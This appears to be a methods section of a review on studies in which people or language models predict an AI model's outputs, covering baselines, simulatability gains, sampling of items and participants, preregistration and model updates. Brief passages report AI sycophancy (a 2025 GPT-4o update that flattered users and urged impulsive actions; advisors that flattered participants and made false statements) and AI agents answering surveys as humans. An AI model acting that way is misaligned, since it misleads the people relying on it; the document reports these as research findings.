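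### The baselines to report

A study can beat one baseline and lose to another, so it should report every baseline that applies.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Always predict the commonest outcome | Yes-or-no forecasters can pick out some of the exceptions |
| Forecast the known base rate every time | Probability forecasts contain information about individual items |
| Use the forecaster's own answer to the question | Forecasters do more than expect the model to agree with them |
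| Use the right answer | Forecasters foresee some of the model's mistakes |
| Repeat the model's previous answer | Forecasters can tell which edits will change the answer |
| Use a statistical model based on question features | Forecasters know more than those features reveal |

To calculate the baseline from forecasters' own answers, the researcher should collect those answers after all the predictions, because answering first may influence the predictions. Suppose a forecaster and a model each get 80% of a set of yes/no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%, so a forecaster who assumes that the model will agree with them will correctly predict 68% of its answers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be as high as 100%. For success forecasts, the equivalent baseline is the forecaster's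 confidence in their own answer.

One baseline is to predict that the model will always give the right answer. On a test where the model gets 90% right, this baseline is 90% accurate. To beat it, a forecaster has to foresee the model's mistakes and, where there is more than one wrong option, which one the model will choose. Forecasters can also fall short of the baseline because they don't know the subject, but giving everyone the answer key removes that problem.

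Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) worried that an explanation of calculus would help people predict a model's answers to calculus questions because the model is often right, even if the explanation contained nothing about the model. They avoid this in *ALMANACS* by using questions with no agreed right answer, such as moral dilemmas.

When forecasters see the model's answer to one question and predict its answer to a similar one, a simple baseline is to predict the same answer again. This baseline's accuracy depends on how the researcher chose the questions.

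The hardest baseline to beat is usually a statistical model, which can use anything visible in the question, such as its subject or length. Suppose a language model gets 98% of arithmetic questions and 60% of legal questions right, and a test has equal numbers of both. Someone who forecasts 98% for every arithmetic question and 60% for every legal question has a Brier score of 0.13. A baseline that forecasts the overall rate of 79% for every question scores 0.166. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster has a skill of 0.22 without knowing which legal questions the model is more likely to get right. If the baseline uses the success rate for each subject instead, the forecaster's skill falls to zero.

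*ALMANACS* shows how strong such a baseline can be. Mills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how likely two small language models were to answer "yes" to questions about unusual scenarios, after seeing ten similar questions with the models' answers. The score was the expected log loss beyond the minimum that the models' own randomness makes unavoidable, so lower is better and 0 is perfect:

| Forecast | First model | Second model |
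|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Answer to the most similar past question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Logistic regression is a standard method that turns weighted features, here numbers representing the meaning of the text, into a probability. It captured most of GPT-4's advantage over the simple average, even though the researchers had deliberately kept scenarios that were difficult for this method. Copying the answer to the most similar question did worse than the simple average for the first model, so a more complex baseline isn't always harder to beat.

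For success forecasts, Pacchiardi and colleagues provide data for training what they call assessors, which estimate a model's chance of success on a question without using its output. The data include the results of 38 open models on 11,383 questions from one benchmark and 5,761 from another. A researcher should train the assessor on questions that are not in the study. Participants who do worse than the assessor have not necessarily predicted badly, because it was trained on thousands of graded answers and they may have seen none.

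### Predicting a classifier without knowing anything about it

Simulatability studies also need to measure how well forecasters do without the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measures an explanation's effect as prediction accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. Because some explanations give away the output, the paper groups items by whether the forecaster could work out the output from the explanation alone, and gives the two groups equal weight in the average.

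Researchers increasingly run these studies with language models in place of human forecasters, because people are slow and expensive. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that these models can score well without any information about the system they are predicting. The researchers had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. One classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative, for example, and another sorted short biographies by profession.

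The researchers chose the items so that each classifier was correct on half of them. A forecaster who always gave the correct category would therefore match only 50% of the classifier's outputs. But the language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories.

To reach that score, the forecasters must have matched many of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier got ten of 20 items right, a score of 70% means 14 matches. At most ten of those can be on items it got right, so at least four must be on items it got wrong, which is 40% of its errors.

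Shared confusions probably explain much of this. For example, a biography of a dentist who performs surgery could lead both systems to answer "surgeon". Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, because both systems would be marked wrong when they gave the correct answer. Choosing half the items from the classifier's apparent mistakes makes such cases more common.

On film reviews, the language models mostly solved the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. When given only the task description, they agreed with the answer key more than 90% of the time. Across all the prompts, they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, about as often as they would have by always choosing the answer in the key.

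Poché and colleagues propose that the forecasters take a shortcut. They mainly classify the text themselves, and the explanations change few of their predictions. Several results fit this:

- Predictions from different prompts, with and without explanations, agreed 77% to 90% of the time.
- The most helpful kind of explanation, a list of concepts behind the classifier's decisions, generally added one to three points for three of the language models. Explanations lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.
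- For "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against. On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods had an average score of 71.2%.
- Telling the language models to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the forecasters didn't use the explanations. Explanations helped more on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is less effective. The forecasters were also fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

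Hiding the category names prevents the shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help just by revealing a name. When the prompt replaces "surgeon" with "Class_0", a forecaster can't classify the text until it works out what the label means. The researchers therefore tested a deliberately empty explanation that revealed only the category's name. It beat the best real method by 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8 points. They recommend including a baseline like this whenever a study hides the category names. They also recommend oversampling the classifier's errors, which makes differences between explanations easier to see, but accuracy on that sample won't apply to ordinary items.

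### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) found larger benefits from explanations. In the study, 18 language models answered questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in one or two details. The predictors always saw the original answer, and they made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions.

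The difference in accuracy is called the simulatability gain. Forecasters who are already accurate have less room to improve, so the researchers divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

This is a skill score for accuracy, with the forecasts made without explanations as the baseline. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. Four of the models show how the two measures differ:

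| Model explaining its answers | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 8.1 points | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 points | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 36.5% |

Gemini's explanations added fewer points than Qwen 3 8B's but had a higher normalized gain, because forecasters predicting Gemini had less room to improve. A paper should report both figures, because "37%" on its own sounds like a much bigger improvement than 11 points.

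The normalized gain becomes unstable when forecasters' accuracy without an explanation is already close to 100%. If accuracy rises from 70% without an explanation to 72% with one, the normalized gain is 2/30, or 7%, and a one-point error in the 72% changes it by about three points. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the normalized gain is 20%, and a one-point error in the 96% changes it to 0% or 40%. An error in the starting accuracy can distort the result more, because it affects both the numerator and the denominator. If the true starting accuracy is 95% but the study measures 97%, the normalized gain comes out as −33%. Mayne and colleagues note this problem, which is small in their main results because their forecasters' average starting accuracy was 64% to 75%.

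Variation between runs also limits the normalized gain. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the highest attainable accuracy, and from that estimated a maximum normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were almost the same, 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its maximum and Gemma's was 38%.

A further comparison tests whether the gain comes from knowledge of the particular model. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. In the main comparison, the normalized gain was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations gave a larger gain in all five model families, so they do contain some extra information, but most of the gain comes from information that another model could also provide.

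Hong and Roth (2026) found the same pattern in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used GPT-5-mini as the forecaster on 1,204 pairs of questions about text passages. Seeing a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points on that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers. Researchers who claim that an explanation reveals how a model works should therefore include another model's explanation as a baseline.

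### Why results from model forecasters may not apply to people

The gain from explanations depends on the forecaster. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The gains still differ when divided by the largest possible improvement, at 34% and 23%. People could start from a lower or higher accuracy than either model, and these figures don't show which.

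Explanations can also help by correcting a bias that people may not have. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a different one in 39% of cases without explanations and 20% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. Always predicting the previous answer would avoid all these errors without an explanation, although it would miss every real change. If people already tend to expect the same answer, they will make fewer of these errors for explanations to correct.

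Language models that stand in for human forecasters may also be more like the systems they predict than people are. They learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes, which would help them in the way Poché and colleagues observed. A person without the same associations would have to learn about those mistakes from the explanation.

*ALMANACS* directly compares people with GPT-4 as predictors, though it uses models from 2023. Mills and colleagues gave ten people the same examples and explanations as GPT-4 for 375 of the questions. GPT-4 predicted better than the people on almost every topic and with almost every kind of explanation. Averaged over all topics, no kind of explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. But on questions about hiring, some explanations helped the people while GPT-4 did equally well without them, so a study that used only GPT-4 would have missed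 the benefit.

Hong and Roth likewise leave open how closely language models' predictions match human understanding. Researchers who use language models instead of people to test many explanations should have people forecast a random sample of the same items, with and without explanations, before claiming that any explanation helps users. In a study of people, a language model given the same materials is a useful additional baseline.

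## Choosing the forecasters and working out the margin of error

How well people predict a model's outputs depends on who they are and what they have already seen of the model. The precision of the result depends on the number of people and the number of items, and is often limited more by the number of items.

### Who makes the forecasts

Most studies recruit from online panels, whose members are paid to take part in research. For example, He and colleagues required participants to live in the United States, to have completed at least ten earlier studies, and to have an approval rate of at least 95%. Their results apply to Americans who do online studies, and to the wider public only if panel members know about as much about chatbots as everyone else. Participants reported using generative AI on an average of two days in a typical week. Every study should report a figure like this so that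 readers can judge how widely its results apply.

Regular users are the right group for finding out whether people who rely on a model know its limits, though they may not be better forecasters. He et al. found that heavy users, paying subscribers and people who had used the model before predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than other participants did. But those choices were about how much money to wager, which few people have watched a chatbot decide, so experience may help more when people predict how a model handles everyday tasks.

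Even people who configure a chatbot can misjudge it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's traits from the instructions they had written for it. Their predictions differed significantly from the researchers' measurements on 11 of 15 traits. They generally overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones.

Researchers sometimes publish forecasts of their own experiments. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) predicted a range for the average score on each of 12 simple language tasks before running any model. All 12 results were above the predicted ranges. For forming plurals, the prediction was 0.30 to 0.50 and the result was 0.96. One mistaken assumption could explain all 12 misses, so they count as evidence about one team, not about researchers in general.

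A model's developers have seen its training and internal test results. Their forecasts show how well people with that knowledge can predict the model, but give little evidence of how well users can. The developers may also have seen the model's answers to the items in the study, so the researcher should ask them whether they have.

### What forecasters see beforehand and learn along the way

If forecasters find out after each item whether they were right, the study measures learning as well as existing beliefs. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, using only its stated confidence. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when high confidence usually meant a correct answer, and from 42% to 69% when it usually meant a wrong one. A ten-trial study and a 50-trial study would therefore produce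 different estimates of the same people's ability. Forecasts of whether a model will succeed will probably improve more slowly, because this confidence signal was unusually informative. Using it perfectly would have given 97% accuracy.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked people to estimate how many questions an AI or another person had answered correctly in each set of 12 trivia questions. Those who then learned the true number changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, their estimates were still about 0.6 questions higher for the more accurate AI systems than for equally accurate people.

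Withholding the outcomes until the end prevents participants from learning from them during the study. To test whether people can learn, a researcher should reveal each outcome after its item and report accuracy by position in the sequence. Either way, each participant should get the items in a different random order, as in the study by Kelly and colleagues. If the hardest items always come last, researchers can't separate the effect of learning on accuracy from the effect of difficulty.

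Examples shown beforehand have a similar effect, so every forecaster should see the same number of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants in the main conditions saw a model's price predictions for ten apartments, along with the actual prices, before guessing its predictions for new ones. The examples should come from the same population as the test items, because otherwise forecasters will learn the wrong base rate from them.

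Participants in He and colleagues' study, like those in Dreyfuss and Raux's, worked through the items themselves before predicting the AI. They made nine economic choices, and their predictions resembled those choices. To check whether people were just repeating remembered numbers, the researchers also asked for a prediction about a problem participants had not faced, dividing 200 tokens with a stranger. People who had been generous in similar problems still expected a more generous AI. Simple repetition is therefore an unlikely explanation, but thinking about their own preferences first may still have influenced participants' predictions. Having a random half of them predict before choosing would test that.

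### Checks and exclusions

A comprehension check should cover the instructions, such as which model people are predicting and what counts as success. It shouldn't test knowledge of the subject, because that would remove forecasters whose ignorance is part of what the study measures.

Exclusion rules must not depend on accuracy. Suppose participants guess at random on 20 yes/no items, and the researcher drops everyone who gets fewer than ten right as "inattentive". The remaining participants will average 57% correct despite guessing. Dropping people who give the same forecast every time is also risky, since a constant 90% may be an honest opinion. The researcher should report the results with and without the exclusions.

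### Forecasters who ask an AI

Participants who use AI are a particular problem here because they can put the question to the target model and copy its response. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) measured how often respondents on seven online platforms failed at least one of five tests for AI. The rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people who took the survey in person. These tests are meant to detect AI agents that complete the survey themselves, and may miss people who only get help from a chatbot.

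In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin looked for that kind of help among participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. They suspected it in 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the Mechanical Turk group (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). The choice of panel mattered less in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), where the results of an experiment on people's use of AI predictions did not differ significantly between the two platforms.

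In the study by He and colleagues, 11% of participants copied text from the page at least once, and their prediction error was about 15% lower than other people's. Some of them may have asked a chatbot. Excluding everyone who copied text moved the average prediction even further from what GPT-4o did.

Copying alone is weak evidence that a participant used AI. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged only people who copied survey text and also either pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. Participants have no reason to paste into a form that accepts only percentages, so a forecasting study needs at least one open question, such as the reason for a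 forecast, for this check to work. Even then, the check will miss someone who photographs the screen and types in a number.

Completion time is also a poor way to detect AI use, because the suspected AI users tended to take longer than the others. Of the suspected users, 67% answered a comprehension check correctly, compared with 91% of the rest, even though current chatbots answered it easily. They may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else.

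Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the suspected rate of AI use fell from 8% to zero, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired, as 29% of responses were then one-word or irrelevant answers. It is better to allow pasting but record it, and to ask about AI use at the end, with payment guaranteed whatever the answer. Comparing the forecasts with those of a smaller, supervised group would show how much undetected AI use affects the results.

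### Why more people do not make up for too few items

Suppose 1,000 people each predict a model's answers to the same 20 yes/no questions. The study has 20,000 predictions but only 20 questions. If the answers to those questions happen to be unusually easy to predict, all 1,000 people will do well, and recruiting another 1,000 will not reveal that the results overstate how well people predict the model.

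Miller treats the questions in a model test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. A forecasting study has a sample of people as well. When every person answers every item, the two samples are crossed, and the standard error of the average score is

√(item variance / number of items + person variance / number of people + residual variance / (number of items × number of people)).

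Item variance measures how much the average score differs between items, and person variance measures how much it differs between people. The residual is the remaining variation, such as one person's lucky guess on one item. If the study scores forecasts against a single draw, the luck of that draw affects every forecaster alike, so it is part of the item variance. Only more items or more draws will reduce its effect.

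With 20 items and an item standard deviation of 0.3, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.3 / √20 = 0.067. Recruiting more people cannot reduce it below this, so a 95% confidence interval extends at least 13 percentage points on either side of the result.

For a fuller example, suppose predictions are right 70% of the time, with an item variance of 0.09, a person variance of 0.01 and a residual variance of 0.11. Each person answers 20 items:

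| People | Items in the study | Predictions | Standard error if predictions were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The same 20 for everyone | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | The same 20 for everyone | 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 200, divided evenly | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 200, divided evenly | 20,000 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

Twenty times as many people barely improve the first design. Giving the original 50 people different selections from a pool of 200 items cuts the standard error by more than half, with no extra work for anyone. (In the last two rows, the residual variance is divided by the number of predictions.)

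A common analysis averages each person's scores and calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages. For 1,000 people and 20 items, this gives 0.004 instead of 0.067, because everyone had the same items, so differences in item difficulty don't add to the spread between people. The smaller figure is correct only for a claim about those 20 items. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), researchers should treat items as a sample whenever they could have used others, even if they did not pick them at random.

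The mistake is most serious when a study compares two kinds of item. Suppose people predict a model equally well on legal and medical questions in general, and 1,000 people answer 20 of each. With the variances above, an analysis that ignores item variance will find a significant difference about 95% of the time, and adding participants brings this false-positive rate closer to 100%.

### Comparing conditions on the same items

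Studies of explanations can avoid most of this problem by using the same items with and without the explanation. An item that is easy to predict then raises both averages, so its difficulty cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Variation in how much the explanation helps on each item remains.

If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across items, the standard error of the difference with 20 shared items and very many people is 0.1 / √20 = 0.022. With a different 20 items in each condition, it would be 0.095. Miller's formula for sample size shows what this means for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

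(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1² / 0.05² ≈ 32 shared items,

or about 566 items in each condition if they are different. Both figures assume an unlimited supply of people, so a real study needs somewhat more.

Using the same people in both conditions also keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but people may carry over what they learned from the explanations. One solution is to give each person explanations on half the items and swap the halves for the next person, so that nobody sees an item twice. If learning is still a concern, separate groups are safer.

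### Calculating the standard error from real data

A mixed model estimates the three variances directly by treating each score as the sum of an overall average, a person effect, an item effect and a residual. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a few lines of R code for this kind of model. If the study compares conditions, the model should also let the effect of condition vary between people and between items, where the design allows it.

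Clustered standard errors are an alternative that makes fewer assumptions. They allow scores within a group, or cluster, to be correlated. Clustering by person alone ignores the correlation between different people's scores on the same item. To account for both kinds of correlation, the researcher can add the variance clustered by person to the variance clustered by item, then subtract the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice. The method works poorly with only a few clusters, so a study with 20 items needs a small-sample correction.

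These adjustments can be large. In the analysis of customer and product data in *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023), ignoring the crossed structure made variances too small by factors of 3 to 954, and therefore standard errors too small by factors of about 2 to 31.

Items can form clusters too. Miller found that standard errors tripled after accounting for this clustering on a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Seven edited versions of one question are also not independent, so the researcher should cluster by the original question. The free software library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated answers and paired comparisons for model tests.

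For a score with no simple formula, such as the AUC or a skill score, researchers can use a bootstrap over both people and items:

1. Draw a new list of people at random from the participants, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new list of items in the same way.
3. Calculate the score from the chosen people's forecasts on the chosen items. A forecast counts six times if its person appears twice and its item three times.
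4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Owen published this procedure in 2007. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes it and cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. When every person answers every item, the procedure counts the residual variance about three times. For 50 people and 20 items in the example above, that raises the standard error only from 0.069 to 0.071.

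Differences between graders are a further source of error if several of them score the outcomes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) split the variance in scores on 141 safety questions by source. Differences between three judges accounted for 44% and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would have helped more than adding questions. A small pilot can show which source of error is largest before the researcher spends the main budget.

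### What to preregister

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting the data. He and colleagues named GPT-4o as the model that would determine accuracy, along with the sample size, the main measure and the regressions. They also said that they would leave a problem out of the main measure if the AI's average choice was almost the same as people's, which turned out not to happen. For a forecasting study, the plan should state:

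- the population of items, the rule for choosing from it, and the number of items
- the target model's version and settings, the number of draws per item, and the grading rule
- who the forecasters are, which examples they see, and when they learn the outcomes
- the main score, including any bins or clipping limits, and the baselines
- the exclusion rules for people and items, including what counts as suspected AI use
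- how the standard error will allow for both people and items.

The plan can have two stages. In a trial described in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), participants had to complete one part of a form before training a model and another before testing it, and couldn't change their answers later. A forecasting team could similarly commit to the items before running the target model, then commit to the analysis before comparing forecasts with outcomes.

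The study plan should also cover what to do if something breaks. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), an early simulatability study, had preregistered hypotheses and three pilots, but its survey still ended early for people who received two of the eight inputs for one type of model on one dataset. If the plan includes a rule for incomplete responses, nobody has to decide which ones to keep after seeing how they affect the result.

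## When the model changes between study and publication

The target model may behave differently or no longer exist by the time the paper appears, even if the study plan names its exact version. Researchers may take weeks to collect forecasts and months to publish them, and companies update their products in the meantime. Readers may then apply the published score to a different model from the one studied.

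### Four kinds of change

A company can replace the model behind a product name, run the same model differently, change the model's instructions or tools, or withdraw the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed what ChatGPT users got under the name "GPT-4o" three times in six days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

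Suppose a researcher had asked people to predict whether ChatGPT would approve of a risky plan, and had collected ChatGPT's answers that weekend. The researcher would have scored the forecasts against a model that was no longer available two days later. The researcher might not have known about the update, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier.

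Answers can also get worse when the model itself stays the same. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). But in August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's models degraded some answers. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and another in Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

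InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the report that Anthropic published afterwards. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for several days each, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The incident record lists the API, through which other programs use the models, among the affected services. Researchers who requested a particular version by name could therefore have received faulty answers too.

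Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right, but only 60% when a fault affects the request. In an hour when the fault affects 16% of requests, the model's success rate is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 60% = 85.2%. If a researcher collects every answer in that hour, people who correctly expected 90% will look about five points overconfident. Collecting answers over several days reduces this risk.

For changes of instructions and settings, the clearest record concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes. One lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third was an instruction to be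 brief. Someone who used the Opus 4.6 model at the default settings would have encountered the following configurations:

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Until March 3 | High effort |
| March 4 to 25 | Medium effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium effort, with the bug |
| April 7 to 9 | High effort, with the bug |
| April 10 to 15 | High effort |
| April 16 to 19 | High effort, with final replies limited to 100 words unless the task needed more |
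| From April 20 | High effort |

In one later test, the brevity instruction lowered the score by 3%. None of the three changes affected the API, so a researcher who collected outputs through it would have seen nothing unusual. Meanwhile, forecasters who used Claude Code every day were learning from a product that behaved differently.

A model can be retired partway through a study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The AI advisor in the first three experiments was the February 2025 version of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had withdrawn it by the fourth, so the researchers switched to the August 2025 version of GPT-5. They had run GPT-4.5 at a temperature of 0.5 but couldn't do the same with GPT-5, which has no temperature setting.

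The two models behaved differently on the same questions. GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When they had to argue for a false answer, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of conversations and GPT-5 never did. Both made false statements in almost all of those conversations. A person who knew exactly how often GPT-4.5 flatters people and expected the same of GPT-5 would have overestimated GPT-5's rate by 32 percentage points.

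### The 2023 drift study

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6% to 23.4%.

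Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that July in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that the paper had shown a change in behavior but no loss of capability. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behavior, which companies regularly adjust through cheaper training afterwards. A model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt.

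Their main evidence was that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. They asked the same question about 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 had nearly always answered "prime" in March and nearly always "composite" in June. On a test made up only of primes, that switch looks like a collapse in ability. They objected similarly to the programming test, which failed code if the model put any other text around it, even if the code was correct.

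The October 2023 revision of Chen and colleagues' paper includes 500 composites, and the 84.0% and 51.1% above come from that balanced set. The June version labeled almost 99% of the numbers composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March version correctly labeled about 70% of the composites and 98% of the primes, so it was not just labeling every number prime.

The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement about March. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model could not identify a composite from its last digit. The March version could apparently spot easy composites but not hard ones.

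Part of the decline occurred because the prompt's instruction to think step by step stopped working. The average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. Without that instruction, the March version was right only 59.6% of the time. These results fit the view that the model's behavior changed, but they don't prove that its underlying ability survived. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the March version had much ability in the first place, because it often listed the possible divisors without checking any of them.

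The distinction between capability and behavior affects what a forecasting study can conclude, but not its scores. Someone who gave GPT-4 an 84% chance of answering these questions correctly was right in March and 33 points too high in June.

### Old forecasts and new models

Large changes within a year are now common. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't a success rate. People could solve every game, while the most advanced models scored below 1% in March 2026.

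By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A person who guessed in March that the best model would score 10% was at least nine points too high at the time. If a journal had published that guess in November, readers comparing it with the newest model would have found it 60 points too low.

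The organizers misjudged the models too. Before the launch, they expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. But in one of the two setups they tested in September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

Scores also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% across two setups and six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, which produced the 99.9%, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, matched the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the standard setup. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

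Even a smaller improvement can make an old result misleading. Suppose people give a model an 80% chance of success on every question, and it succeeds 82% of the time. From the formula for the expected Brier score, they score (0.80 − 0.82)² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. Now suppose a successor gets 98% right and people's forecasts stay the same:

| | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82% | 98% |
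| Forecast on every question | 80% | 80% |
| Error in the average forecast | 2 points too low | 18 points too low |
| Brier score | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| Skill relative to the base rate | 0.00 | −1.65 |

The Brier score improves by almost two thirds even though people's forecasts are now much further from the truth. Their error adds 0.032 to the score, but the part that comes from the model's mixture of successes and failures falls from 0.148 to 0.020. The skill score does show that the forecasts have become worse relative to the baseline.

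### Comparing studies of different models

Two studies of different models can therefore disagree even if people haven't changed. Suppose a later study of the successor uses new participants, and their average forecast is 90%. The Brier score is now 0.026, so people seem to have become much better at predicting AI. But they underestimate the model by eight points, compared with two in the first study, so they also seem to have become worse. The average forecast rose by ten points, while the model's success rate rose by 16. Readers can work this out only if both papers report the average forecast and the success rate, not just the difference between them.

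The questions usually change between studies as well. If the earlier model is still available, a researcher can run both models on both sets of questions, which separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new questions. If it isn't, the researcher can run the new model on the old questions and compare the results with the published ones.

Scoring the old forecasts against the new model is also useful for measuring how wrong people would be if they kept their old beliefs. But the score doesn't measure how well people predict the new model, because the original forecasters were predicting the old one and may have changed their views since.

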